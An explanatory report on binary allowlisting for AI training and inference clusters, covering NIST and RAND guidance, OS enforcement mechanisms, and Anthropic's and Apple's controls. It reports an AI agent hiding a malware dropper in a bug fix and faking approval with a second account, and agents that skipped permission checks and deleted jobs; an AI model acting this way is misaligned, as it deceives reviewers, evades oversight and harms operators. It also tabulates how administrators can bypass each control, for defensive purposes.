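# Execution control and binary allowlisting for AI training and inference clusters

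## What runs on an AI cluster and what an allowlist does

Execution control limits which software a machine may run. It usually uses an allowlist, which is a list of approved programs, and a rule called default-deny, which blocks any program not on the list. Companies already use default-deny on kiosks, office laptops and some servers.

An AI cluster is a group of servers, called nodes, that have GPUs or other accelerators and share a fast network. Developers use clusters to train large models or serve them to customers. The most valuable thing on a cluster is the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that hold the model's abilities. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, gives a reported training cost of $78 million for GPT-4 and an estimated cost of under half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words) for running a model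 once someone has it. Someone who steals the weights avoids the training cost and can remove the developer's restrictions.

### Default-deny

Antivirus software blocks files it recognises as malicious and lets everything else run, so a program that no vendor has catalogued gets through. An allowlist stops that program because nobody approved it. In the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) *Guide to Application Whitelisting* (an older term for allowlisting), Sedgewick, Souppaya and Scarfone (2015) judge allowlists potentially much more effective than antivirus against unknown malware, because attackers increasingly tailor malware to a single target. The argument is, if anything, stronger for AI developers, because an intelligence service that wants one company's weights has every reason to write a tool nobody has seen before.

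NIST's catalogue of security requirements, Special Publication 800-53, includes both approaches as controls. Control CM-7(4), reproduced in SPARTA, the Aerospace Corporation's database of threats to spacecraft, prescribes an "allow-all, deny-by-exception policy", under which an organisation lists forbidden programs and lets all others run. CM-7(5) requires the opposite. According to STIGViewer's *Authorized Software — Allow-by-exception*, an online copy of the control, an organisation must identify its authorised programs, enforce a "deny-all, permit-by-exception policy" under which only those programs run, and review and update the list at an interval it sets. NIST includes CM-7(5) in its baselines for moderate-impact and high-impact systems, meaning federal systems whose compromise would do serious damage or worse.

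The organisation decides which programs CM-7(5) applies to. NIST's accompanying discussion allows them to be identified at different levels, from whole applications down to scripts, drivers and shared libraries. Its examples don't include firmware, containers or code that runs on a GPU. An AI developer could formally comply with CM-7(5) and still leave large parts of a node unchecked.

What an allowlisting tool does also depends on its mode. In audit mode, it logs violations but blocks nothing. Sedgewick and colleagues recommend starting in this mode to find out what enforcement would break. In enforcement mode, the tool blocks files, but products differ in how they treat a file that is on no list. Some refuse it, some ask the user, and some let it run, as antivirus software does. A company that says it uses "allowlisting" may have any of these setups.

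### Four ways to identify approved software

The simplest rule approves every file in a given folder. An attacker can get around it by adding a file to the folder, so the rule is only as secure as the folder's permissions. Administrators like these path rules because they don't need updating when a patch changes the files. Rules based on filename or file size are even weaker, because an attacker can copy an approved name or pad a malicious file to the approved size.

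A digest is a short cryptographic fingerprint of a file, and it changes if any bit of the file changes. Nobody can swap or alter a file on a digest list unnoticed without breaking the cryptography. An attacker therefore has to get a malicious file's digest onto the list, by deceiving whoever approves files or taking over the system that maintains the list, or else exploit a flaw in a file that is already listed. Outdated, vulnerable versions of a file can still run, because their digests stay valid until someone removes them. Every patch also produces new digests that must be added. To keep up, many products let administrators name "trusted updaters", programs whose output joins the list automatically. Anyone who controls a trusted updater can add malicious files to the list.

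With code signing, a publisher attaches a cryptographic signature to its software, and the machine checks the signature instead of the individual file. A rule such as "run anything from this vendor" rarely needs changing. An attacker can get around it by stealing the vendor's signing key or by using a genuine but old release with a known vulnerability. Sedgewick and colleagues also describe a milder problem, which is that the rule allows all of the vendor's products, including ones the organisation never wanted. They consider signatures combined with digests the most accurate scheme overall, but one that takes a lot of work to maintain.

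Provenance is a signed record of the source code and build process that produced a file. A provenance rule might admit only files that the company's own build servers made from reviewed code. To get a malicious file admitted, an attacker then has to get a change past the reviewers, take over a build server, or steal the key that signs the records.

These methods would have handled a December 2022 attack differently. *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a NIST draft (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), cites the attack, which targeted PyTorch, a widely used software framework for training models, through a malicious dependency named torchtriton. A path rule covering Python's package folder would have let torchtriton run, because installers put packages there. A digest list would have stopped it, unless someone had approved its digest along with the rest of that day's updates. A rule requiring a build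 record from PyTorch's own build service would also have stopped it, provided that service was sound.

### From power-on to the first training step

A server runs a lot of code before its operating system loads. The baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer on the motherboard that lets administrators control the server remotely, runs its own firmware as soon as the machine has power. The motherboard's firmware, UEFI, initialises the hardware and starts the operating system. Network cards, GPUs and storage controllers have firmware too.

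After the operating system and its drivers have started, a local agent of the cluster's scheduler (typically Slurm or Kubernetes) receives a job and starts a container, a package that holds the job's program and the software it depends on. Inside the container, Python starts, imports its packages and loads compiled libraries such as Nvidia's CUDA. The job reads the training script and often a file of saved weights. A compiler may then produce new GPU kernels, the small programs that run on the accelerator, while the job is running, which is called just-in-time (JIT) compilation. The first training step happens only after these steps.

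Guo and Tomlinson name most of these components. For each one, the table adds a possible enforcement point, the component that checks an item against the policy and can block it. This is usually whatever loads the item, since the loader is the last component that can block it. Containers can be checked earlier, through admission control, where the scheduler runs a check before the job starts. The last column gives the coverage to expect from a conventional allowlisting tool on the node's operating system.

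| Layer | What executes | Possible enforcement point | Covered by a conventional allowlist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management controller | BMC firmware | Boot code in the controller's chip, or a separate security chip on the motherboard | No |
| Motherboard | UEFI firmware | The processor's boot code, or the same security chip | No |
| Devices | Firmware of network cards, GPUs and storage controllers | Each device's own boot code | No |
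| Operating system | Boot loader and operating-system kernel | UEFI, through its Secure Boot signature check | No |
| Drivers | GPU, network and storage drivers | Operating-system kernel | Often |
| Cluster software | Slurm or Kubernetes agent, container runtime | Operating-system kernel | Yes |
| Container image | The job's packaged programs and files | Admission control in the scheduler; the container runtime on the node | Only file by file, as programs start |
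| Interpreter and compiled libraries | Python, CUDA, the compiled parts of PyTorch | Operating-system kernel | Yes, if the tool also checks libraries |
| Python code | Packages and the training script | An internal package server, when engineers build the image; the interpreter, at import | Rarely, because the program that starts is Python |
| Generated GPU kernels | Code compiled during the run | The compiler, the GPU driver, or the accelerator if its hardware can check signatures | No |
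| Model file | A checkpoint or downloaded model in a format that can carry code | The loading library, which can refuse such formats; the storage system, by digest | No |

A conventional tool covers the middle of the stack. Everything beneath it starts earlier and runs with more privileges. Guo and Tomlinson rank firmware attacks among the most significant threats to an AI data centre, because firmware is highly privileged and an implant there survives reinstalling the operating system or even replacing the disk. A baseboard management controller (BMC) can change boot settings and install firmware updates, so an intruder who controls one can alter the system that enforces the allowlist. This is one reason security engineers want attestation, a signed report from the hardware of what it has loaded.

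The upper rows have a different problem. Sedgewick and colleagues note that most allowlisting tools check files in storage, not what happens to them in memory. A freshly compiled GPU kernel won't be on a list drawn up before it existed. Model files look like data, but those in Python's pickle format, long the usual one for PyTorch checkpoints, can contain instructions that run when a program loads them. Guo and Tomlinson report a significant rise in incidents involving malicious models on public model-sharing sites such as Hugging Face.

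### What the control should prevent, and what it cannot

Four threats recur in this field, and in each of them the attacker commonly wants to run something that the owner did not approve.

- Theft of weights. An intruder on a node needs some way to find the weights, read them and send them out. They can fill terabytes, so the job usually calls for software of some kind.
- Sabotage of training. An altered library can quietly corrupt a run that takes weeks. Guo and Tomlinson also cite research in which Rowhammer, a technique that flips bits by hammering neighbouring memory cells, worked on GPUs and badly degraded a model's accuracy.
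- Tampering with a served model. Someone replaces the weights or the serving software, and customers receive a model that nobody signed off. This can happen by accident too.
- Persistence after a break-in. The intruder leaves behind a program, preferably in firmware, that restores access after the defenders have cleaned up.

Guo and Tomlinson count employees, contractors and administrators as potential insider threats. They also include AI agents, because these now act autonomously within the data centre.

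The most obvious gap in an allowlist is the misuse of approved programs. If an administrator's file-copying tool is on the list, an attacker with the administrator's password can use it to copy weights, and the allowlist won't stop them. Security people call this general approach living off the land. RAND classifies such cases as "Running Unauthorized Code" even when the attacker introduces no new code. Its example is return-oriented programming, where an attacker strings together fragments of a legitimate program already in memory. Some flaws expose data even if the attacker can't control what the server executes. Heartbleed, a bug in the encryption library OpenSSL that became public in 2014, let outsiders read a server's memory by sending malformed requests, and OpenSSL would have been on almost every allowlist.

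Other attacks bypass an allowlist because they don't need to run an unapproved program on the cluster. An attacker can poison the training data, or a rival can query a public model at scale and train an imitation on its answers. RAND lists 38 ways of stealing weights in nine categories, including bribery, wiretaps and armed break-ins, and warns that extra investment against unauthorised code does not make up for gaps in the other categories. The value of an allowlist therefore depends on how well the routes it doesn't block are defended.

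### RAND's security levels

How much protection a cluster needs depends on who is trying to get in. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and defined five security levels by the attacker that a system can probably withstand:

- SL1: amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random.
- SL2: professionals who make an opportunistic or moderate effort.
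- SL3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders, such as a disgruntled employee.
- SL4: most standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies.
- SL5: most of the top-priority operations of the world's most capable states. The claim here is weaker, that a system could plausibly be said to stop them.

"Strict application allowlisting (especially for sandboxes)" first appears at SL4, next to a requirement that all software meet Level 3 of SLSA, a public framework for grading provenance. SL3 arguably requires a looser version, because it includes the measures of another NIST document, SP 800-171, and STIGViewer lists that document's requirement 3.4.8 as the equivalent of CM-7(5). But 3.4.8 accepts a blocklist as an alternative, so an organisation could reach SL3 without default-deny.

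SL4's demand for an allowlist is in some tension with its demand for hardware enforcement. At that level, RAND no longer trusts software assurances at the most critical points, and an allowlist in the operating-system kernel is a software assurance. Together, the two demands suggest that an allowlist meant to stop intelligence agencies needs support from the lower rows of the stack, where conventional tools do not reach.

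The levels cover only theft of weights, so a system at SL4 may still be open to sabotage. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed increasingly about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. The measures that hurt productivity most were the most controversial. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community.

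### Four views of what to approve

People who support execution control still disagree about what to trust, for example when a researcher edits a training script and wants to add a Python package.

Under the strictest form of allowlisting, the organisation approves every file before a job starts. Someone examines the job's scripts and packages and records their digests. This gives the tightest control over what may run, but researchers have to wait for approval.

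An allowlist can instead rely on a reputation service, which estimates how trustworthy a file is from its prevalence, age, publisher and history on other machines, so staff don't have to sort unknown files by hand. A popular package passes immediately, but a researcher's script is harder to assess because it exists nowhere else and has no history.

A third approach is to trust the build process. A researcher submits a change, a colleague reviews it, and a build server packages the result in a signed container. The cluster accepts the container because of its signature, and nobody inspects the finished files one by one. Security then depends on the reviewers, the build server and its signing keys.

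Advocates of confinement let the job start immediately, in an environment where it cannot reach the protected weights or the outside network. They accept that some of the code will be bad and focus on containing it. A cluster can also use both approaches. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes a strict allowlist for the systems that touch the most sensitive weights and confinement for experiments elsewhere.

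## The case for approving every executable in advance

Supporters of strict allowlisting argue that the owner of a machine can list the programs it needs, because someone installed each of them for a reason. A list of harmful programs would always be incomplete, because attackers can write new ones.

Attackers also can't use trial and error to prepare malware that gets past an allowlist. They can buy the common antivirus products and privately alter a file until none of them detects it. This doesn't work against a list of approved digests, because the altered file's digest isn't on the list either.

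Mistakes are also easier to notice with an allowlist than with antivirus software. If an administrator forgets to approve a program, an employee will complain the first time it fails to start, whereas a malicious file that antivirus software misses may go unnoticed for months. On a server that should only run a few hundred known programs, a refused launch is a useful alarm, because it means either that a colleague changed the software without registering the change or that an intruder is on the machine.

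AI agents that can write attack code make the case for default-deny more urgent, but they also show its limits. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the security blog ai.rud.is's reading of a report by the AI developer Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute ran one challenge 122 times in July 2026, and in ten runs a model acted against real targets on the internet. In the most serious case, an agent offered an open-source project a real bug fix with a dropper (a small program that installs other malware) hidden inside, then used a second account to fake approval for the change. Default-deny would have blocked any unapproved program the dropper tried to install. But if the project had accepted the fix and a company had then approved the project's next release, the dropper itself would have been on the company's allowlist.

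### Official guidance and the evidence behind it

In their NIST guide, SP 800-167, Sedgewick and colleagues recommend allowlisting most strongly for high-risk machines, where security matters more than the freedom to install things. For ordinary office computers, they recommend first doing a risk assessment of whether the benefit outweighs the disruption. They add that an allowlisting tool gives the organisation an inventory of its software, and that after a break-in, staff can search every machine for the digest of a malicious file found on one.

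The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), Australia's signals-intelligence and cybersecurity agency, goes further and includes "application control", its name for allowlisting, in the Essential Eight, a set of baseline measures it recommends to organisations generally. In *Implementing Application Control*, ASD tells organisations to identify approved applications, write rules for them, maintain the rules through change management and validate them at least once a year. It accepts rules based on digests or publisher certificates, and path rules if permissions stop users from changing the folder, but not rules based on filenames. It does not count some looser measures as application control, including a portal of approved downloads and a cloud service that looks up a file's reputation before it runs.

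ASD's maturity model, which grades how fully an organisation has adopted the Essential Eight, requires allowlisting on workstations at Level 1, adds internet-facing servers at Level 2, and covers the remaining servers only at Level 3. Training cluster nodes would normally be in that last group, so a company could reach Level 2 with no allowlist on them.

These recommendations have less measured evidence behind them than their strength might suggest. The best-known figure comes from ASD, which estimated in the early 2010s that allowlisting, patching applications, patching operating systems and limiting administrator rights would together have prevented at least 85% of the targeted intrusions it responded to. ASD was judging its own cases after the fact, and the figure doesn't separate the effect of allowlisting from that of the other three measures. It also predates large AI clusters. The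 case for allowlisting a GPU node therefore rests mostly on the reasoning above, and on whether the tools can enforce the list against someone who has already got in.

### How Windows and macOS check a program

Few AI clusters run Windows or macOS, but the people who administer them often work on laptops that do.

Microsoft's tool is App Control for Business, formerly Windows Defender Application Control. When a user opens a program, a code-integrity component in the Windows kernel checks the file's digest and signature against the active policy before Windows maps the file into memory as executable code. It applies deny rules first, then allow rules. If no rule matches, the policy can still allow a file that a trusted installer wrote or that Microsoft's reputation service rates as trustworthy. Otherwise the program doesn't start. Windows repeats the check for each library the program loads,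 and the same policy can cover drivers.

Administrators write the policy as a text file, convert it to binary form and place it in a system folder or on the boot partition. Signing the policy makes it harder to tamper with. A local administrator can remove an unsigned policy by deleting the file and rebooting. If the policy is signed and Secure Boot is on, deleting the file stops Windows from starting, and any replacement must be signed with a key that the existing policy names. To change the policy, an intruder with administrator rights then also needs the company's signing key, which the company can keep on another machine.

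Santa is an open-source tool for macOS. Google created it, and North Pole Security now maintains a successor. When a user starts a program, macOS pauses the launch and passes the details to Santa, which looks up the file's digest and signature in a local database of rules. Santa applies the most specific matching rule, so a company can approve everything a vendor signs and still block one bad release by its digest. If no rule matches, Santa lets the program run in Monitor mode and blocks it in Lockdown mode.

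Santa checks less than App Control does. It controls whether a program may start, but it doesn't check scripts or the libraries a program loads after starting. On a Mac that the company manages centrally, a configuration profile fixes Santa's settings and can stop the user from removing it. On an unmanaged Mac, an administrator can uninstall it.

### How Linux checks a program

Some Linux mechanisms control whether a file may run, while others only guarantee that a file or disk has not changed.

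Red Hat's *fapolicyd* service works most like a conventional allowlisting product. When a process tries to run or open a file, the Linux kernel holds the request until fapolicyd allows or denies it. The service looks the file up in a database of trusted files and applies the first rule that matches. The database contains files from the package manager's records and any the administrator adds, so installing an official package adds its files automatically. By default, fapolicyd trusts a file by its path and does not check its contents, so administrators must turn on digest checks to guard against altered files. Anyone with root access (full administrator rights) can also stop the service with one command, and the kernel then lets any waiting requests through.

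*Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) appraisal* puts the check inside the Linux kernel. Each protected file has a label in the file system that holds either its digest or a signature. When a program starts, or loads a library as executable code, the kernel computes the file's digest and checks it against the label. If the label is a plain digest, a root user can edit the file on the running system and Linux will update the label to match. If the policy requires a signature, the root user would need a private key to sign the edited file, and the company can keep that key off the node.

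*dm-verity* protects a whole disk volume. When engineers build the volume, a tool divides it into blocks, usually of 4 KiB, and computes a digest for each. It then packs those digests into new blocks, computes digests of these, and repeats until a single root digest covers everything. A SHA-256 digest takes 32 bytes, so a 4 KiB block holds 128 of them. A 10 GiB volume has 2,621,440 data blocks, which need 20,480 blocks of digests, then 160, then 2, then 1. The tree adds less than 1% to the volume's size. When a program reads a block from the disk, Linux checks it against the tree up to the root digest, and the read fails if anything differs. Because Linux checks each block as it is read, a node doesn't have to verify all 10 GiB before it starts.

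fs-verity applies the same technique to individual files. Once someone enables it for a file, Linux makes the contents read-only and checks each part as a program reads it. Neither fs-verity nor dm-verity is an allowlist by itself, because a root user can work around both. Root can delete a file protected by fs-verity and put an ordinary one in its place, or attach a volume that dm-verity doesn't protect and run programs from there.

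Integrity Policy Enforcement (IPE), written by Microsoft engineers and added to the main Linux kernel in 2024, enforces a policy on which files may run. A policy might permit execution only from a dm-verity volume with a valid signature. When a process tries to run a file, IPE checks where the file comes from and relies on dm-verity to guarantee the contents, so IPE doesn't compute the file's digest itself. The policy can also allow individual files that fs-verity protects.

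| Mechanism | When it checks | Where the policy sits | How a local administrator could get around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| App Control (Windows) | When Windows maps a program, library or driver into memory | System folder or boot partition | Delete an unsigned policy and reboot; a signed one with Secure Boot resists this |
| Santa (macOS) | When a program starts | Local database, usually synchronised from a company server | Uninstall it, unless central management prevents that |
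| fapolicyd (Linux) | When a process runs or opens a file | Rule files and a trust database on the node | Stop the service |
| IMA appraisal (Linux) | When a program starts or loads a library | In the Linux kernel, from rules loaded at boot; labels on the files | Change the boot settings, unless a signed boot image fixes them |
| dm-verity (Linux) | When a program reads a disk block | Root digest in the boot settings, or a signature on it | Run programs from another volume |
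| fs-verity (Linux) | When a program reads part of a file | Digest attached to the file | Replace the file with an unprotected one |
| IPE (Linux) | When a process runs a file | In the Linux kernel, with signed updates | Switch it to log-only mode, if root keeps the necessary privilege |

The last column matters most for a cluster because an attacker who wants the weights will usually try to gain root access first. A check that root can switch off then serves mostly to raise an alert, which is still useful if it reaches another machine before the intruder can suppress it. Even IPE can be switched off, although Linux logs this and an administrator can remove the privilege it requires after the node has started. A flaw in the Linux kernel itself could defeat every Linux mechanism in the table.

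### What suits a fleet of identical nodes

An allowlist is in some ways easier to use on a cluster than in an office. A cluster may have thousands of nodes, but they should all be the same, whereas an office has hundreds of laptops with different software. A read-only system image under dm-verity probably suits a cluster best, with IPE to block programs from anywhere else and Secure Boot to protect the start of the boot chain.

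Engineers build the image once, with the operating system, GPU drivers and scheduler agent inside, and sign its root digest. Every node starts from that image, so a single signature approves thousands of files on thousands of machines, and nobody maintains a list of digests by hand. Nodes are also easy to compare, since every healthy one should report the same root digest. If an intruder changes something in memory, a reboot restores the approved system, though it doesn't remove an implant in firmware.

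The drawback is that engineers can't patch a node in place. They have to build a new image, test it, move the running jobs elsewhere and restart the node. During a training run that lasts weeks, they would normally wait until a job has saved its progress, but an urgent fix may mean interrupting the run before then.

IMA with signatures suits a fleet that engineers update package by package, because each file carries its own signature. It requires a way to sign every file and a file system that preserves the signatures, which can be difficult with the shared network storage that clusters use. fapolicyd is the easiest to adopt and suits login servers and management machines, where people need different tools. On a compute node it gives the least protection of the three, because root can stop it.

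All this covers the node's own operating system. The documentation for IPE describes it as a tool for fixed-purpose devices whose owner builds all the software, and a node's operating system fits that description fairly well. A researcher's job doesn't fit it, because the job arrives in a container with its own copy of Python and dozens of packages. A strict IPE policy would block them unless the container also came as a verified volume. A developer who wants strict control has to either bring container images into the same signing process or write an exception that lets in most of the code the cluster exists to run.

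### From inventory to enforcement

Sedgewick and colleagues divide a rollout into five phases: initiation, design, a tested prototype, deployment and ongoing management. Most of the practical work is finding out what the machines actually run.

On a cluster, engineers could begin with a freshly built node and record everything on it. They should not take the inventory from a machine that has been in use for a year, because it would include any malware already there. The inventory has to include libraries as well as programs.

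Audit mode comes next, and what happens during it matters more than how long it lasts. A week of ordinary training might never run the program that restores a saved run after a crash, or the vendor's diagnostic tool that technicians use when a GPU fails. If engineers enforce the list before they have seen these programs run, they will discover the omissions during an outage. A sensible test period therefore includes a restart from a saved checkpoint, a failed node, a driver upgrade and an emergency debugging session. Reviewers then have to decide whether the program behind each logged violation belongs on the list, because approving the entire log at once would defeat the purpose.

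Enforcement usually starts with a small group of machines and widens as the number of unexpected blocks falls. On a cluster, the first group could be nodes that serve an established model, because their software changes least. The team also needs a tested way to restore service if a bad rule stops the scheduler agent on every node, and must protect that recovery route as carefully as the policy itself.

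Some programs will not fit the rules, and someone will ask for an exception. Each exception needs an owner and an expiry date, or the list slowly fills with programs nobody remembers approving. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), a report on security for its most capable models, listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among the work still to do. The report didn't single out the allowlist, but allowlists tend to collect exceptions.

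### Anthropic's allowlist

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has described allowlisting on employees' devices in several documents since 2024. It makes no similar claim in those documents about its cluster nodes.

Anthropic's update page for its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, includes a non-binding plan from October 2024 (Anthropic, 2026). The company planned to let only approved software run on every endpoint, meaning an employee's laptop or workstation, and called this "Binary authorization for endpoints". Any software that needed local installation would go through a strict approval process, and the company would manage the execution policies centrally. For software the company builds and deploys, the plan instead called for provenance records for packages and security team review of infrastructure changes.

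Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) also lists binary authorization among the measures the company expected to use to ensure that "only trusted code and hardware is used" in developing models. The announcement from the same month suggests a narrower scope than that phrase, which on its own could cover a training cluster. In the announcement, Anthropic named "endpoint software controls through binary allowlisting" as one of more than 100 security controls for AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), the tier of protection it was introducing with Claude Opus 4.

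In its full ASL-3 report, Anthropic wrote that the allowlist, together with software that detects attacks on endpoints, blocks "less sophisticated malware on Anthropic devices". The company identified six routes of attack and matched the allowlist to one of them, the compromise of employee devices such as laptops and phones. It treated attacks on cloud infrastructure as a separate route, and signature checks in the build pipeline as a separate control. The report doesn't describe every control, so a cluster allowlist may exist, but Anthropic didn't claim one. For models that run in partners' data centres, it required equivalent security. Its examples included integrity verification and code review by several people, but not allowlisting.

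Anthropic wrote in its February 2026 risk report, "Only pre-approved software can execute on employee devices." This rule helps protect weights on a distant cluster because of two other controls on the same list. Only approved, company-managed devices can log in to systems that contain weights, and sensitive operations fail if they come from outside approved network locations. An attacker with a stolen password therefore can't use their own computer and needs a foothold on an employee's machine, where the allowlist applies. The design is reasonable, but it does little against someone who breaks into the cluster through a flaw in an exposed service or a poisoned package in a training job.

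Anthropic also did not design these protections for the strongest attackers. The February report excludes sophisticated insiders, whom it defines as people who have or can request access to systems that process weights. It also excludes states capable of novel attacks. On RAND's scale, described above, Anthropic's stated aim is closer to SL3 than to SL4, the first level to include strict allowlisting.

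The 2026 policy relies less on named controls than earlier versions, whose specific lists Anthropic described in February as "overly rigid". In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections but allows the specifics to change. Under that wording, the company could replace its allowlist with another measure if the result were at least as robust. For the whole industry, it recommends "centralized controls on third-party applications and software updates" against opportunistic theft, and security roughly at RAND's SL4 for more dangerous capabilities, but it does not promise to meet those recommendations on its own.

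Allowlisting was still one of ten controls in the August 2026 risk report, as ai.rud.is notes. Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten and didn't say which, so an outsider can't tell whether the allowlist has a known weakness. The blog also describes an incident on a cluster with very sensitive resources. An employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task, and old instructions led it to start further agents that skipped the usual permission checks. One of them deleted a large number of jobs, probably by mistake. An allowlist probably wouldn't have prevented the deletion, because an agent can delete jobs with the same scheduler commands that employees use every day.

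### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple has gone much further with the servers for Private Cloud Compute, a system it announced in June 2024 to run AI models for requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. The servers use Apple's own chips and a reduced operating system derived from iOS and macOS. Apple's technical description, *Private Cloud Compute* (2024), sets out a strict form of default-deny.

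When a node starts, the chip checks the first software it loads, and each stage then checks the next. The operating system runs only code whose digest is in a "trust cache", a list that Apple has signed and approved for that node. The Secure Enclave, a separate security processor on the chip, loads the list, and nobody can add to it while the node is running. The system also forbids programs from generating new machine code as they run. Apple left out remote shells and general debugging tools, so its engineers can't log in to a server to diagnose a problem. They see only logs and measurements specified in advance.

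Apple also tries to prevent itself from secretly changing the software on its servers. It publishes the software images of its production releases and records their digests in a public log that it can add to but cannot edit without detection. Before sending a request, an iPhone requires attestation from the server and encrypts the request only for servers whose software appears in the log. An Apple employee who wanted to put a spying tool on the servers would have to list it publicly first or break the hardware checks. Apple offers up to $1 million to a researcher who can remotely run arbitrary code with full privileges on a server.

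Apple's system shows that a company can run a large inference service with a closed list of programs, but not how many attacks the list has stopped. Apple also had advantages that most AI developers lack. It designs the chip, the firmware and the operating system, so it can place a check at each stage. Frontier developers typically rely on accelerators from Nvidia, Google or Amazon, often in other companies' data centres. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic said in its August report that protecting weights is getting harder, partly because of added computing capacity from providers with uneven security.

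Inference is well suited to advance approval because the serving software changes at planned releases. Requests change every second, but they are data. The same approved program reads each one, runs the model and returns an answer, so new requests need no further approval. If the software needs a fix, engineers can put it through a release process and install the result on every node.

Research code changes often. A researcher may edit a training script ten times in an afternoon, add a package to test an idea and let PyTorch compile new GPU kernels for each version. Under Apple's rules, the edited program would need a new signed release, and compiling the kernels would still fail. Reinforcement learning on programming tasks is harder still, because the model being trained writes thousands of small programs and the system must run them to see whether they work.

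A developer could still require advance approval for every executable on its inference fleet and in the operating system of every research node. But copies of the same weights are often also stored on the research clusters where people test and fine-tune the model, and a thief will choose whichever copy is easier to reach.

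## The case for letting reputation decide

Every patch brings new digests, so staff who maintain an allowlist by hand never finish it. Reputation vendors offer to take over most of this work. If a vendor's service has recorded the same file on millions of machines for months without signs of trouble, a customer's machines can run it without staff review.

Microsoft added this option to Windows in 2017 for customers who wanted an allowlist but couldn't impose central control, because the business needed flexibility or because employees resisted. The option could draw on a catalogue of billions of apps and other program files. VMware makes much the same case for Carbon Black App Control, an allowlisting product that Bit9 created, VMware later owned and Broadcom now sells. VMware argues that automatic approval gives employees more freedom and administrators less to maintain. Engineers at Google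 met the problem on a larger scale. *CAMP* (Rajab, Ballard and colleagues, 2013) describes a reputation system for the files downloaded by 200 million browser users. The engineers' slides list "Binary whitelists do not scale" among the difficulties.

The Australian government has taken both sides. ASD, as described above, does not count a cloud reputation lookup as application control. Yet ASD's own Australian Cyber Security Centre (2022) published a sample policy for a small business that allows any app Microsoft rates as reputable, partly because the policy is easy to maintain. A small business may have nobody to maintain a list of approved apps, so its realistic alternative is no control at all. A frontier AI developer does have people who can maintain a list for its cluster, though it might not for some of its laptops.

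### From a digest to a decision

In Carbon Black App Control, an agent on each machine intercepts programs as they start. Administrators' existing decisions take precedence, so a file they have banned stays banned however good its reputation. For other files, the customer's App Control server compares the rating in Carbon Black's cloud database with a threshold the administrators chose. If the file reaches the threshold, it runs at once and the server starts sending the approval to other machines, according to Broadcom's *How do File Reputation Approvals work?* Otherwise, it stays unapproved, and the customer's policy determines whether the agent blocks it.

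The ratings run from 0 to 10, and VMware lists "unknown" as a separate result. Broadcom's *App Control*, a support article, names seven factors behind them:

- where the file came from
- who signed it, and how far the service trusts that certificate
- whether antivirus scanners flag it
- whether it has a known vulnerability, and how serious that is
- how long the service has been seeing it
- when the service first saw it
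- how common it is on other machines.

Prevalence and age count heavily because a tool that an attacker writes for one victim is a new file that almost nobody else has. Broadcom keeps the formula secret, so customers can't predict how a new release will score.

Microsoft's Intelligent Security Graph (ISG) gives coarser ratings. When a program matches no rule in a company's App Control policy, Windows sends the file's digest and signing information to Microsoft's cloud, where a machine-learning system classes it as known good, known bad or unknown. Windows runs only the known good files. Microsoft processes the underlying data every 24 hours, so a file's rating can change, and a company can make Windows check it again after every reboot. On a cluster, a program that ran on Monday might then fail to start when a node restarts on Thursday. Microsoft recommends explicit rules for anything critical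 to the business.

Smart App Control, a simpler feature for people's own Windows computers, is less strict about unknown files. It accepts unsigned programs only if the ISG predicts that they are safe, but it also accepts programs signed with a certificate from an authority in Microsoft's trusted programme. An unknown developer can therefore get a new program accepted by buying a certificate. Microsoft's *Smart App Control Frequently Asked Questions* offered no way to exempt a single blocked app. The user could turn off the whole feature or ask the developer to sign the app. Windows disables Smart App Control on company-managed computers, and Microsoft directs businesses with their own software to App Control.

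### Managed installers

A company that already distributes its software centrally can allow the programs its distribution tool installs. Microsoft's *Automatically allow apps deployed by a managed installer* describes how this works in App Control. An administrator names a distribution tool, such as Microsoft Intune, as a managed installer. Windows then monitors that tool and any process it starts, and tags each file they write to disk. App Control lets a tagged file run unless a rule forbids it. Unlike a reputation service, this works for a program that exists at only one company.

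The tag records how a file arrived, not what it does. If an installer opens the new program as soon as it finishes, Windows also tags any files the program writes during that first run, which may accidentally approve extra components it downloads. When a program updates itself, the new files have no tag and may not start. Malware with administrator rights may be able to bypass the rule. Microsoft therefore recommends the rule for machines whose users have ordinary rights and whose software all comes through the distribution tool.

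### Approval by vote

Google tried another way to avoid a central approval team. *Peer reviewed 'allow' and 'deny' software installation decisions to enable scalable protection* (Suh and Saltonstall, 2021) describes Upvote, a server that let employees approve programs for one another. Upvote worked with Santa on Macs and with Carbon Black's product on Windows.

When an employee opened an unknown program, Santa blocked it and Upvote showed the results from VirusTotal, a website that checks files with dozens of antivirus scanners. The employee could then vote to allow the program. Once the votes reached a first threshold, only the people who had voted could run it. Upvote allowed it for the whole company once the votes reached a second, much higher threshold. Anyone could also flag the program as malware, which suspended the vote until an administrator had looked at it.

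With two thresholds, a mistake initially affects only the computers of the people who made it. The company also learns about programs that nobody meant to install, because users see an unexpected request to vote when those programs start. North Pole Security, which now maintains Santa, claims that voting let Google keep more than 100,000 Macs in Lockdown mode for over a decade. That is good evidence that a large engineering company can work under the system, but it does not show how much malware the voters let through.

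Voting works better for approving a new text editor than a research program. Perhaps only two people in a lab understand a given experiment, and both may want it to run today. Anyone with two accounts could also meet a low threshold by voting twice. In the July 2026 test described above, an AI agent used a second account to fake approval of its own change, and it could try the same with a vote.

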